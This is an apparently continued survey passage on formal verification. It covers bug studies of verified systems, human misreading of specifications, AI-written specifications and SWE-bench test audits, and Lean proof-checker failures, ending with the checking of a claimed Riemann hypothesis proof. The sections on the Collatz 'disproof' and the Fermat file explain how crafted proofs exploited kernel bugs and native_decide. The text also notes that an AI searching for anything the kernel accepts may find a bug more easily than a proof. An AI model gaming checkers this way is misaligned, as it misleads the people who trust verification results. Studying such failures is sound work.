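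Fonseca and colleagues also sorted a year of bug reports from four unverified distributed systems in practical use. Of 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols. They do not present this as a direct comparison with the verified systems, because the unverified ones are much larger and have many users who report bugs.

A rough calculation shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Protocol bugs are only about 2 percent of the 555. If each of the 16 bugs in the verified systems had the same chance of being in a protocol, there would be none with probability

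$$\left(\tfrac{543}{555}\right)^{16} \approx 0.70,$$

so the zero would not be surprising. But most of the 555 bugs were in storage and management features that the prototypes largely lacked. Communication, recovery, logging and protocols account for 58 of them, and 12 of those 58 were in protocols. If the 11 bugs in and around the shim layer had followed that pattern, the probability of no protocol bugs would be

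$$\left(\tfrac{46}{58}\right)^{11} \approx 0.08.$$

This assumes that the bugs are independent and that both kinds of search were equally good at finding protocol bugs. Fonseca and colleagues looked specifically for protocol bugs and spent more than eight months on the search, which makes finding none stronger evidence. The study therefore supports the view that proof removes protocol bugs, but three prototypes and 16 bugs are too few to establish it firmly.

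Jones (2017), in *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a post to the system safety mailing list, objects that verified systems should be compared with systems checked by other techniques, and asks which technique produces the most reliable software for the same resources. The objection is fair because neither study gave two teams the same budget and told one to write proofs and the other tests, so neither shows that proof was the best use of the effort.

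### Can people tell what a specification says?

Fonseca and colleagues admit that they did not notice at first that IronFleet's specification allowed repeated requests. Bugrara (2019), in *User Experience with Language-Independent Formal Verification*, an account of verifying Ethereum programs, writes that formal verification is premised on specifications being much easier to understand than programs. One of Bugrara's own specifications says that a function returns the length of its input, but a separate line restricts it to inputs shorter than $2^{16}$ bytes. The proof doesn't cover longer inputs, and a reader who skips that line will think it does. The real limit was higher, but Bugrara could not quickly work out what it was.

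Siu, Leahy and Mann tested how well people can judge specifications in *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (2023). They gave 62 people specifications for an agent playing capture the flag on a grid, written in signal temporal logic, a formal language for how quantities may change over time. Participants had to judge whether each specification would keep the agent safe and let it complete its task. On average, they were right 45 percent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points. They tended to approve specifications, so they did worse on invalid ones, which a reviewer is supposed to catch, than on valid ones.

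Familiarity with formal methods and level of education were both statistically significant factors in accuracy. People were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right, and those who knew formal methods were especially prone to overconfidence. The experiment used one notation and one game, and engineers who know a system well might do better at reading its specification. Still, the results count against the assumption that people can check a specification simply by reading it.

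*Little Tricky Logic* (2022), by Greenman and colleagues, looked for the misunderstandings behind such errors in linear temporal logic, an older and simpler relative. They used three written surveys and a round of interviews in which people reasoned aloud, and asked researchers and students to translate between formulas and English and to match formulas with sequences of events. One recurring mistake was to leave out "always". Suppose an engineer wants every request to receive a reply:

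$$\text{request} \rightarrow \text{eventually reply}$$

$$\text{always}\,(\text{request} \rightarrow \text{eventually reply})$$

The upper formula applies only to the first moment. If the first request arrives at the fifth moment and nobody ever replies, the upper formula is true and the lower one is false. A verifier given the upper formula would accept a system that ignores every request after the start. People probably forget the "always" because the English sentence "if there is a request, there will be a reply" doesn't contain the word either.

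### Language models as authors of specifications

Researchers also test how well language models write specifications. A specification can be too weak, so that incorrect programs satisfy it, or too strong, so that some correct programs do not. Two 2025 benchmarks, VERINA and CLEVER, use the proof assistant Lean to check for both faults in different ways.

VERINA tests a model's specification against examples of correct and incorrect behaviour, so it can miss faults that the examples don't reveal. The best model in its original evaluation got about half of the specifications right. CLEVER requires a proof, covering every input, that the model's specification is equivalent to a hidden one written by people. A good specification can still fail because nobody finds the proof or because the hidden specification is wrong.

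Both benchmarks use small, self-contained tasks. *SWE-PROOF* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) instead uses SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems that users reported in open-source Python projects. Each problem comes with the developers' fix and tests that the AI system doesn't see. For every problem, Ma and colleagues had AI agents write a formal specification, a program, and a proof that the program meets the specification.

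In one of the problems, a plotting library drew its axes too short and cut off part of the graph. The specification requires a box that contains every point and has at least one point on each side. For the points (1, 2) and (4, 3), the only such box runs from 1 to 4 horizontally and from 2 to 3 vertically.

If the specification only required every point to lie inside the box, it would be too weak, because a box from −1,000 to 1,000 in both directions would pass. The benchmark checks that the original faulty program fails the specification, but this would not reveal the weakness, because that program left points outside the box and would fail the weaker version too. Another check makes small changes to the correct program, such as reversing a comparison, and requires most of the changed versions to fail. Reversing a comparison here would also leave points outside, so this check could miss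 the weakness as well. Ma and colleagues therefore also tell language models to act as adversaries and try to write a wrong program that passes, such as one that returns the huge box.

The adversaries check whether a specification is too strong by looking for an input on which it disagrees with the repaired software. A rule that the sides of the box must not touch any point would fail this check immediately.

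A proof about one function needs assumptions about the functions it calls. Ma and colleagues tested these assumptions with random inputs, and compared a runnable version of each verified program with the real software on at least 100,000 inputs. Deciding whether a specification matches the problem description still takes judgment. Language models made that judgment, and people inspected only some of the results by hand.

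Ma and colleagues then gave one model, Claude Opus 4.8, only the problem description and the existing software, and asked it for a specification. Three AI auditors looked for faults, and a specification passed if a majority accepted it on all five criteria. The table gives percentages for three verification tools:

| Result of the audit | Nagini | Velvet | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed on every criterion | 46.0 | 60.0 | 61.4 |
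| Left out part of what the problem required | 52.2 | 38.0 | 37.2 |
| Ruled out correct behaviour | 11.2 | 12.4 | 15.6 |
| Let a faulty version of a function pass | 5.6 | 2.8 | 3.4 |
| Excluded legitimate inputs | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.8 |
| Made a bad assumption about existing code | 5.0 | 0.0 | 0.8 |

On average, 56 percent passed. By far the most common fault was omission. For example, if a repair involves four functions, the model might write accurate specifications for two and none for the others. Ma and colleagues call this a lack of "faithfulness". The term usually has a broader meaning, because a formal statement can also be unfaithful by misstating what it does cover.

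### Does a specification help the model repair the software?

With no specification, the model's repairs passed the hidden tests for 85.0 percent of the problems. When the model had to write its own specification and verify its program against it, the repairs passed for 83.8 to 85.6 percent, depending on the verification tool. When Ma and colleagues supplied the specification, the pass rate rose to about 95 percent. They conclude that writing the specification is the bottleneck.

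When they told the model only which functions and files needed changing, it solved 88.2 percent. When it also wrote and verified its own specification, it solved about 91 percent on average, although they scored these repairs more strictly. The difference is only about three percentage points, but writing a specification may help once somebody has told the model what to cover. This fits the finding that its specifications mostly fail by omission.

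When Ma and colleagues gave the model a specification in structured English instead of a formal language, it passed the hidden tests for 97.8 percent of the problems, more than with any formal version. The benefit on this measure therefore seems to come from the specification's content rather than its formality.

Ma and colleagues argue that only formal specifications close the gap between passing the tests and being correct. With a formal specification, nearly all the repairs that passed the tests also passed a stricter check. With structured English, the repairs for 17.8 percent of all the problems passed the tests but failed the stricter check. However, the stricter check was not the same for both. The formal versions needed a proof against the specification and a judgment that the proved program matched the repair. For the English version, an auditor searched for any input on which the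 repair behaved differently from the developers' own repair. If the specification left some behaviour open, a difference there would count against the English version but not against a formal one, so part of the apparent advantage of formal specifications may come from the scoring.

They also report that the model's own specifications failed the audit in 92 percent of the cases where its repair failed the tests, and in 51 percent of the cases where the repair passed. A model that misunderstands a problem will probably get both the specification and the repair wrong, so this difference doesn't show that better specifications would cause better repairs. About half of the repairs that passed came with a faulty specification, so someone who read only the specification would often misunderstand the repair.

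### Tests that are too loose and tests that are too strict

For most software, the tests are the closest thing to a precise specification. In SWE-bench Verified, a repair counts as correct if it passes the hidden tests. Such tests can be wrong in the same two ways as a formal specification.

To look for tests that were too loose, Ma and colleagues took the 425 repairs that Claude Opus 4.8 had got past the hidden tests without help. For each one, an AI auditor tried to write a new test that the model's repair failed and the developers' repair passed. It succeeded for 134 of them, or 32 percent. (The paper's figure of 26.8 percent is a share of all 500 problems, although the text describes it as a share of the repairs that passed.)

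The audit is good evidence that the tests miss a lot, but it may overstate how many repairs were wrong. It uses the developers' repair as the specification, and a repair contains many choices that nobody asked for. For example, if the problem description doesn't specify what should happen when a list is empty, one programmer might return zero and another might report an error. A new test could distinguish the two repairs without showing that either is unacceptable.

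In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that AI models often failed to solve. It found that at least 59.4 percent of them (about 82) had flawed tests that rejected correct solutions.

The 59.4 percent rate cannot be generalized to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose the 138 problems from those that models often fail. A test that rejects correct solutions makes models fail, so the other 362 problems probably have a lower rate of such tests. If none of them has this fault, the rate for the whole benchmark is $82/500$, or 16.4 percent, which is the minimum the audit supports. If 5 percent of them do, the rate is about 20 percent.

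The selection also makes the audit less likely to find tests that are too loose, because models tend to pass problems with such tests, which keeps them out of the sample. Ma and colleagues examined only repairs that had passed, so they could not find tests that were too strict. Neither audit's percentages describe the benchmark as a whole, because each audit sampled cases where one kind of error is concentrated.

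The strict tests may also affect the result with supplied specifications. The agents that wrote those specifications could see the hidden tests, and they adjusted each specification by asking whether a program could meet it and still fail a test that the repair should pass. If a test requires something that the problem description never mentions, the specification may require it too. Some of the rise from 85 to 95 percent could therefore come from giving the model arbitrary details of the tests. Ma and colleagues checked that the specifications did not give away the repair, which is a different kind of leak from giving away what the tests require.

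They also applied their method to SWE-bench Pro, a collection of larger problems. It worked with all three verification tools for 242 of 266 Python problems. In 22 of the other 24, conditions on a function's inputs and outputs could not express what the repair changed. Most of these repairs only renamed or moved code, which a programmer may have good reasons to do. These results show how widely the method applies, but they are not an audit of the benchmark's tests.

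### Where the faults collect

In the compiler and the distributed systems, proof seems to have removed the expected faults, namely mistakes in implementing a stated property within the code it covers. The remaining faults were mostly at the edges of the proof, where unverified code passes data in and out, where a formal description stands in for a processor or a network, and where one tool reports another's result. Fonseca and colleagues note that these edges usually amount to only a few hundred lines of code. They built testing tools for them that detect 13 of the 16 bugs they found.

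The faults in machine-written specifications and in tests are mostly requirement gaps. These gaps seem to be more common when more of the intention still has to be put into words. A C compiler's specification is unusually complete because people had already written a standard for the language, whereas a bug report may be a few sentences from a user.

Fonseca and colleagues suggest why verified parts do so well. A verified part can violate a property that people care about only if the program has a mistake and the specification or verifier has another that hides it. IronFleet's specification had an omission, but its program had no matching mistake, so it still removed duplicates.

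This protection depends on the two mistakes being independent. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program fails to meet some requirement with probability 0.1 and its specification omits the same requirement with probability 0.1. A faulty program then passes verification with probability 0.01 if the mistakes are independent, but 0.1 if the same misunderstanding causes both, which is no better than having no proof. De Millo and colleagues had asked for the same independence. Its absence may explain why Claude Opus 4.8 gained nothing from verifying its repairs against its own specifications. If the model missed a function that needed changing, it would probably leave that function out of both the repair and the specification.

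One way to find omissions in a specification is to break the program deliberately and verify it again. If the broken version passes, either the change was harmless or the specification leaves something out. Fonseca and colleagues automated this for IronFleet. Their tool took an average of 18 to 8,015 attempts, depending on the function, to disable duplicate removal without causing verification to fail. A person still had to decide that the specification should require duplicate removal, and IronFleet's developers disagreed that it should.

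## Observations of proof checkers used in mathematics

A theorem about whole numbers does not depend on how a network treats duplicate messages, and the only physical thing that has to behave as expected is the computer running the checker. The two remaining kinds of failure are a formal statement that differs from what mathematicians meant and a checker that accepts a faulty proof.

Mathematicians took up proof checkers partly because human referees could not fully check some proofs. In 1998 Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof that no arrangement of equal spheres is denser than the way greengrocers stack oranges. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* recounts that a panel of twelve referees spent four years on the proof and was left "99 percent sure" of it. Hales then decided to have a computer check every step,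 a project that ran from 2003 to 2014.

### How Lean checks a proof

Most recent cases involve Lean, a language for writing both programs and proofs. Leonardo de Moura developed the first version at Microsoft in 2013 to prove code correct, according to Computational Complexity (2026). A very small theorem in Lean looks like this:

```
theorem swap (a b : Nat) : a + b = b + a := by
  exact Nat.add_comm a b
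```

The first line is the statement that $a+b=b+a$ for all natural numbers $a$ and $b$. The second line is the proof, which cites a theorem from Lean's library. In the terms used so far, the statement is the specification and the proof is the artifact. A user who has no proof yet can write `sorry` in its place. Lean then accepts the theorem provisionally and prints a warning, so people can state an open problem in Lean before anyone solves it.

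In Lean, a large program called the elaborator translates what the user wrote into a complete proof in a minimal language. A much smaller program, the kernel, then checks that proof step by step. As in Edinburgh LCF, a mistake in the elaborator should only cause the kernel to reject a proof. But the elaborator also translates the statement being proved, and the kernel cannot check whether that translation matches what the user meant.

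Most proofs in Lean may use three standard axioms: roughly, that equivalent statements are equal, that one can choose an element from any non-empty collection, and that objects deliberately grouped together become equal. The command `#print axioms` lists every axiom a theorem depends on, and `sorry` appears in that list as an extra axiom. Mathlib, a shared, volunteer-maintained library, supplies definitions and theorems from much of modern mathematics, so a newcomer does not have to define basic concepts such as prime numbers.

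### Two problems of Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed hundreds of problems, some only in passing. Thomas Bloom collects them on a website, and others have translated many into Lean. In two cases from late 2025, a correct proof did not solve the intended problem.

Problem 707 is about *Sidon sets*, which are sets of whole numbers in which no difference occurs twice. For example, {0, 1, 3} has differences 1, 2 and 3. It is also a *perfect difference set* modulo 7, because the remainders 1 to 6 each occur exactly once as a difference (subtracting in the other order gives 6, 5 and 4). Erdős asked whether every finite Sidon set is part of some perfect difference set. Boris Alexeev and Dustin Mixon found a Sidon set that is not. They then discovered a forgotten counterexample published some 80 years earlier, and this made them want a formal proof. Neither knew Lean, so they had ChatGPT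 write several thousand lines of it.

In *Erdos 707* (Xu, 2025), a discussion on the Lean community's chat site, Kim Morrison relayed the paper's reassurance that nobody needed to fear ChatGPT had proved the wrong theorem, because a public collection already contained a formal version of the problem. Thirteen minutes later, Andrew Yang quoted another sentence from the paper, which said that this formal version was "in fact incorrect for a subtle reason".

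The reason was that it allowed the modulus to be zero. Two numbers have the same remainder modulo $v$ if $v$ divides their difference. Zero divides only zero, so modulo 0 no two different numbers count as the same, and a perfect difference set has to produce every non-zero integer exactly once. Such a set is infinite, and any finite Sidon set can grow into one:

1. Pick a difference $d$ that the set does not have yet.
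2. Add two new numbers, $x$ and $x+d$, with $x$ very large. This supplies $d$.
3. The other new differences have the form $x-a$ or $x+d-a'$, with $a$ and $a'$ already in the set. They are too large to match any old difference, and they could match each other only if $a'-a=d$, which step 1 rules out.
4. Repeat this for the next missing difference, without end.

If the modulus may be zero, the answer to the question is yes, whereas the answer to Erdős's question is no. A checker would have accepted a valid proof of the wrong answer. Bhavik Mehta did write a Lean proof of the infinite case the same day, after Alexeev had tried and failed.

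The right statement of Problem 124 was less clear. In November 2025 Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, proved the problem in Lean. In *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Nguyễn, 2025), another discussion on the same site, Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College asked for someone who knew the problem to check the statement "before everyone goes crazy". Bloom replied that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked this question in at least one source. But Erdős had asked two versions, and Aristotle proved the easier one, from two problem collections of 1997. Its proof apparently does not address the harder one, from the original 1996 paper.

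Bloom thought Erdős might have meant the harder problem both times and miswritten it in 1997, though he called this pure speculation. He noted, as weak evidence against it, that the 1996 paper does not mention the easy argument, so Erdős and his coauthors may have overlooked it. A proof checker cannot determine which problem Erdős had in mind.

The formal version of Problem 124 also had a fault. It initially included an unintended extra hypothesis, according to *Formal Conjectures* (2026), a paper about the collection that both cases drew on. This was harmless because Aristotle's proof never used the hypothesis, and a proof of "if $H$ then $A$" that doesn't use $H$ is also a proof of $A$. If the proof had used it, the theorem would have been weaker than either of Erdős's versions.

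### 291 corrected statements

The Formal Conjectures collection, which Google DeepMind released in May 2025, contains 7,559 statements in Lean, of which 1,642 are open problems. Its maintainers have corrected 291 statements that did not say what they should, and they sorted the errors by origin:

| Origin of the error | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lean read the syntax differently from the author | 9 | a misplaced bracket |
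| Lean's numbers or operations behaved unexpectedly | 103 | $3-5=0$ for natural numbers |
| The author misrepresented the source | 140 | a missing hypothesis |
| The source left a convention unstated | 23 | a claim meant only for large numbers |
| A later source misreported an earlier one | 15 | "at most" dropped |
| The source was mathematically wrong | 1 | Erdős Problem 728 |

The first three rows, 87 percent of the total, are translation errors. Some are hard to spot. In one problem, the task is to determine whether the ratio $f(n)/n$ grows without limit. A misplaced bracket in the Lean version changed the question to whether the ratio equals infinity for infinitely many $n$, which is impossible for a ratio of two whole numbers.

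Another definition, meant to describe polynomials whose coefficients are all odd, required the coefficient of every power of $x$ to be odd. In Mathlib, as in ordinary algebra, the polynomial $3x+1$ has coefficient 0 for $x^2$ and all higher powers, and 0 is even. No polynomial fitted the definition, so any claim about all such polynomials would have been vacuously true. The corrected definition applies the requirement only up to the highest power that occurs in the polynomial.

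The remaining errors came from the mathematical literature, and formalization helped expose them. Problem 978 asks whether infinitely many values $f(n)$ are free of high prime powers. Repeated attempts to formalize it showed that the question needed several more conditions, including that no high power of a prime divides every value, because otherwise the answer would trivially be no. Experts would probably have assumed this condition, but it must be stated explicitly for a proof checker. Bloom now regularly corrects the wording on his website because of such discoveries.

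The 291 corrections amount to about 4 percent of the collection, but this is not an error rate because it counts only the errors people found. *Formal Conjectures* gives a better estimate for a fixed set of 100 statements from an early version, in which an audit found at least 14 unfaithful statements. Seven of these had shifted slightly in meaning but were still at least as hard as the intended problem. Four were impossible to prove as written. The other three were dangerous because they were weaker than intended, so someone could prove one and claim the real result.

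Only half of the 100 statements were research problems. Most of the others were simple tests of definitions, which nearly always come with a proof and so are less likely to be wrong. If all 14 faults were among the 50 research problems, the fault rate for those problems would be 28 percent. None of the 100 was an open problem, so the audit doesn't measure how many statements of open problems are wrong.

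### How the maintainers look for wrong statements

Someone with expertise in both Lean and the relevant mathematics has to review every contribution. Contributors who add a definition should also prove simple facts about it, such as that a familiar example satisfies it. Such supporting statements make up more than a third of the collection. An attempt to test the definition of odd polynomials by proving that $3x+1$ satisfies it would have failed at once.

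The maintainers also run AlphaProof, DeepMind's automated prover, on the whole collection to try to prove or disprove each statement. When people inspect its successes, they mostly find mistakes in the statements. This is a form of the selection effect described earlier for optimizers. Suppose that 3 percent of the 1,642 open problems are accidentally too easy, and that the prover solves all of these and 1 percent of the rest. These rates are invented, although 3 percent matches the share of weakened statements in the audit. The prover would then solve about 49 misstated problems and 16 correctly stated ones, so about three-quarters of its apparent discoveries would result from errors in the statements. The maintainers therefore inspect any claimed solution of an open problem by hand.

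Problems that ask for an answer need additional care. If the question is "which numbers have property $P$?", a solver could answer "the numbers with property $P$" and prove this correct in one line. According to *Formal Conjectures*, Lean can verify that an answer leads to a valid proof but not that the answer is mathematically meaningful. The meaning of the question can also depend on the answer. If a user writes `1 / 2 * 2 =` and leaves the right-hand side open, the solver may fill in the rational number 1 or the natural number 0. Both are provable, the second because Lean rounds down when dividing natural numbers, so $1/2$ equals 0. The maintainers prevent this ambiguity by fixing the type of number in advance.

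Some problems are not yet within the collection's reach. In the discussion of Problem 124, Buzzard gave the example of the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a Millennium Prize Problem, which asserts that two quantities attached to an elliptic curve are equal. At the time, Mathlib had elliptic curves but neither of the two quantities. Anyone who wants to state the conjecture must first define them, and each new definition could introduce an error like the one about odd polynomials.

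### A "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture

The Collatz conjecture is about a procedure that takes a positive whole number, halves it if it is even, and otherwise multiplies it by 3 and adds 1. Repeating this from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. The conjecture is that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and nobody has proved it.

On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a Lean file, written with the help of AI, that appeared to disprove it. The file contained no `sorry`, and Lean's kernel accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the trick to a short proof of "False", from which any statement follows, and reported it as issue 14576. According to De Moura's postmortem, which skybrian quotes in *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576*, the developers had a fix ready within an hour.

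The bug was in how the kernel handled certain definitions of new data types. A type can have a parameter that its contents never use, like a label on a box that has no effect on what is inside. When someone used such a type inside the definition of another type, the kernel built an internal copy without the parameter, discarding the parameter's value before checking it. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nested-unused-param"*, which preserves the case as a test for other checkers, puts a malformed expression there that treats an object of one type as if it belonged to an unrelated type. The result is a proof of "False" that uses no axioms, so `#print axioms` would not have revealed it.

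An ordinary user would not have run into this by accident, because the elaborator does check the label. Whoever wrote the file had to bypass the elaborator and send the definition directly to the kernel. De Moura describes the fault as a bug in the implementation, not a flaw in Lean's logic, which makes it an evaluation gap.

The usual protection against such a bug is a second checker. Chris Bailey's nanoda, a separate implementation of the kernel written in Rust, did check the label. But the version from a week earlier had an unrelated bug: it did not verify the type name given in an expression that extracts part of a type. Kumar hid such an expression in the place that the official kernel skipped, so both checkers accepted the file.

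The usual argument for a second checker is that two programmers are unlikely to make the same mistake. Here the official kernel and nanoda had different bugs, and one file still got past both. If two checkers each wrongly accept one faulty proof in a million, for unrelated reasons, both would accept the same faulty proof by chance about once in $10^{12}$ cases. That calculation does not apply to a proof that a person or an AI system has built to trigger both bugs. Kumar believes the timing was a coincidence, but he cannot rule out that the AI model had seen the report of the nanoda bug. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its developers had copied that part of the design.

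A second checker still helps, because the attack needed two separate bugs and the nanoda version current at the time would have stopped it. The release notes for Lean 4.32.2 (2026) therefore advise anyone who may receive malicious proofs to update both Lean and nanoda.

This was one of several kernel bugs that summer. Version 4.32.1 of Lean (2026) had fixed another only six days earlier, which Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. Version 4.33.0 of Lean (2026), released on 10 August, lists more. Because of two of the bugs on its list, including the one behind the Collatz file, even people who followed the recommended procedure for checking untrusted proofs could accept an invalid proof, unless they also used an outside checker.

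Nanoda had also failed before. It was supposed to work out certain rules for each data type independently and compare them with the rules in the file, but it compared the file's rules with themselves. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "nat-rec-rules"* describes a false proof that exploits this fault. Nanoda accepted the proof until Bailey's project fixed the fault. The warehouse employee who copies the number on the screen onto the counting sheet makes the same mistake.

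Most of these bugs can be triggered only by deliberately strange code, which people writing proofs in good faith have no reason to produce, so the bugs do not show that many existing Lean theorems are false. They matter more when an AI system searches for anything the kernel will accept, because a kernel bug can be easier to find than a proof.

### A false proof with a visible extra axiom

The security company Trail of Bits soon produced a false proof of a different kind. The company's *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* presents a few lines of Lean that seem to prove a theorem that took Andrew Wiles years to prove. The editor shows blue ticks beside the lines.

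The false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem uses a function that extracts part of a text. By its logical definition, the function returns an empty text when asked for one byte at an extremely distant position, but the faster compiled version returned the whole text. Lean's `native_decide` command runs compiled code and accepts the result as true. It is therefore possible to prove by ordinary reasoning that the extracted part is empty, and by `native_decide` that it contains the words "a truly marvelous proof". Both Fermat's Last Theorem and its negation follow from this contradiction.

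`native_decide` adds its result to the proof as a new axiom, and the kernel correctly checked that the theorem follows from the axioms it was given. The command `#print axioms` lists the three standard axioms and a fourth whose name contains `native_decide`, so readers can see that the proof also relies on the compiler. *Formal Conjectures* rejects any solution that uses `native_decide`, so it would have rejected this one.

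The Collatz and Fermat files looked equally convincing in an editor. Reading the list of axioms is enough to expose the Fermat proof, but exposing the Collatz proof requires a corrected or different kernel.

### Checking a proof too long to read

In the discussion of Problem 707, Jason Rute recommended a procedure for checking proofs by strangers or AI systems. One person prepares a short file with only the theorem's statement and the definitions it needs. A program called SafeVerify then checks that the full file proves the same theorem and uses only permitted axioms. If both checks pass, people have to read only the short file. The Lean Focused Research Organization (Lean FRO), a non-profit that develops Lean, offers a similar tool called comparator.

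The comparison is necessary because a theorem can look right and mean something else. A file can redefine a symbol such as $<$ before using it in the theorem, and a reader who looks only at the theorem will not notice. In a later discussion, Rute (2025) mentions a proposal to give each open problem its own file, so that anyone who receives a supposed solution can quickly reply that it changes the theorem or assumes extra axioms.

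A statement written before the proof existed is especially useful because its author could not have adjusted it to fit the proof. In 2026, people used existing statements in Formal Conjectures to confirm a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture and a solution to the Hopf problem about the six-dimensional sphere.

Anthropic has announced a complete formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem in 13 million lines of Lean. The statement is easy to check. If $n$ is greater than 2, no positive whole numbers satisfy $a^n+b^n=c^n$. The main possible mistake is failing to exclude zero, which Lean counts as a natural number, because $0^n+1^n=1^n$ would then be a counterexample. Trail of Bits mentions the announcement only in passing and names neither the people who checked the statement nor the checkers that accepted the proof. These omissions matter less than in the cases below, because mathematicians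 had accepted Wiles's proof decades earlier.

### Navier–Stokes, with an external force

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. The official Millennium problem offers four statements, and a proof of any one of them would count as a solution:

- A and B: with no external force, a smooth flow always stays smooth.
- C and D: for some smooth starting flow and some smooth external force, no smooth solution lasts for all time.

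A and C are about fluid in unlimited space, while B and D are about a flow that is periodic in every direction. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a proof of C and D.

OpenAI took its formal statement from the Formal Conjectures collection and, according to *Formal Conjectures*, changed only technical matters such as imports and notation. So the people who wrote and reviewed the statement did not need it to be provable. This is better than letting the prover write the statement, though the collection's statement of Problem 707 was wrong. *Formal Conjectures* does not say which checkers besides Lean accepted OpenAI's proof.

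Even a perfect formal proof of C leaves A undecided, because a flow might break down under a particular external force but always stay smooth without one. Someone who reads that AI has "solved Navier–Stokes" may well think of the case without a force. The formal proof matches the official problem, but that problem may be broader than the question some mathematicians most wanted answered.

Acceptance of a proof also involves more than correctness. ENTER.CO's *Claude ayudó a probar la hipótesis de Riemann* reports that OpenAI ran 10,000 AI systems in parallel at a reported cost of 15 million dollars. A group that calls itself the Association for Human Mathematics has objected, on grounds unrelated to whether the theorem is true, to presenting such work as an advance of the discipline.

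### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved the Riemann hypothesis with the help of the company's AI model Claude. He published a four-page note and a Lean library of about 17 million lines in 175,187 files, but no conventional paper.

The hypothesis is about the zeta function $\zeta$, which is closely connected with how the prime numbers are distributed. This function is zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann conjectured that all its other zeros have real part $\tfrac12$. Mathlib's version says that for every complex number $s$,

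$$\text{if } \zeta(s)=0,\ s \ne 1 \text{ and } s \text{ is not a trivial zero, then } \operatorname{Re}(s)=\tfrac12.$$

The condition $s \ne 1$ is needed because the zeta function is undefined at 1, but a function in Lean must return a value for every input. Alpöge did not write this definition, which Loeffler and Stoll (2025) had reported more than a year earlier in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*. It fits on one line, but its meaning depends on Mathlib's longer definition of $\zeta$. There is good evidence that the longer definition is correct too. Loeffler and Stoll's project developed the theory of such functions far enough to prove a classical theorem about primes, and a wrong definition would probably have hindered that work.

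Eight days before the announcement, Buzzard had published four questions to ask about any proof called "verified in Lean". According to Xataka, they are whether the statement is right, whether the code compiles, whether it proves exactly that statement, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. On 21 November the Lean and Mathlib communities answered all four in favour of the proof. In a joint statement quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), they certified that "both the statement and the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis are correct". The Lean FRO and the Mathlib Initiative, which supports the library's development, endorsed the joint statement.

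Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, published a detailed log of his own checks. Head Topics' *リーマン予想の証明をClaudeと共同で完成、Leanで検証完了* (2026) summarises them:

- All 175,187 files compiled without errors.
- The main theorems depend on the three standard axioms and nothing else, which excludes both `sorry` and the Trail of Bits trick.
- Nanoda accepted the complete proof in about 28 minutes, and another checker, con-leche, in a little over three.
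- Lean4lean accepted every file, although five of them first ran into a limit on the number of steps and passed only after Sutherland raised it.
- Con-leche's comparison tool confirmed that the library proves the five theorems it is supposed to prove, including Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.

Sutherland also checked whether the proof yields other statements that mathematicians know to be equivalent to the Riemann hypothesis. Rushby similarly advises challenging a specification by deriving what should follow from it. If Mathlib's definition of the zeta function were subtly wrong, a familiar consequence about prime numbers would probably not follow.

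After the events of July, the most serious worry was that Claude had found a kernel bug instead of a proof. The communities ran their checks on an export, a plain list of proof steps with no active code, which protects against code that interferes with the checker while it runs. This would not have been enough against the Collatz file, whose bug also worked through an export, so the number and variety of checkers matter. Lean4lean adds less protection than its separate name suggests, because it shares parts of the official kernel's design.

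The joint statement gives more weight to con-leche and another checker, con-ron, because their developers have formal proofs that these programs cannot accept an incorrect proof. (ENTER.CO credits nanoda with such a proof too, probably by mistake.) Such a guarantee would rule out the kind of bug behind the Collatz file. If it is also meant to cover Lean's logic, as Mint's account suggests, then by Gödel's second theorem it must rest on assumptions stronger than that logic, though this would worry few mathematicians.

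Two checks with Lean's official kernel were unfinished on 22 November, according to ENTER.CO, although that kernel had already accepted each file separately. *Гипотеза Римана* (2026), a Russian news report, identifies them as a recheck of the complete export and an end-to-end check. These omissions seem minor because other checkers had already accepted the same export, and an independent rebuild on an isolated computer had reproduced all 61.5 billion bytes of it. Sutherland put the probability that something was wrong at about zero.

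### What acceptance still requires

Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, called the proof "exceedingly likely to be correct" but added that no human understands it yet. Alpöge doesn't claim to understand it either. He writes in his note that Claude far outpaced him near the end, and he acknowledges that the argument uses methods outside his field. Although De Millo and colleagues had expected nobody to believe a long formal proof that people had not read and discussed, experts believed this one within a day, after dozens of them had rebuilt the library themselves. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* says that nobody can offer anything closer to a confirmation for now.

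The certificate covers less than some reports suggested. Alpöge's library also proves a generalized Riemann hypothesis, but only for Dirichlet L-functions. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) points out that this leaves out broader versions of the conjecture. Readers can't tell from the word "generalized" alone which version the checkers accepted.

On 22 November, the day after the communities certified the proof, the Clay Mathematics Institute's website still listed the Riemann hypothesis as unsolved. The listing is not a sign of doubt, because the institute considers a prize only after a solution has appeared in a qualifying publication, at least two years have passed, and mathematicians generally accept it, as International Business Times' *Anthropic Mathematician Claims Claude Helped Prove Riemann Hypothesis* explains. Journals don't normally print a library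 of 17 million lines, so somebody will probably have to write a version for people to read. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has already circulated a draft that explains the methods, and Alpöge says he wants to simplify the argument and present it himself.

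## How certificates state their scope, and surveys of how readers take them

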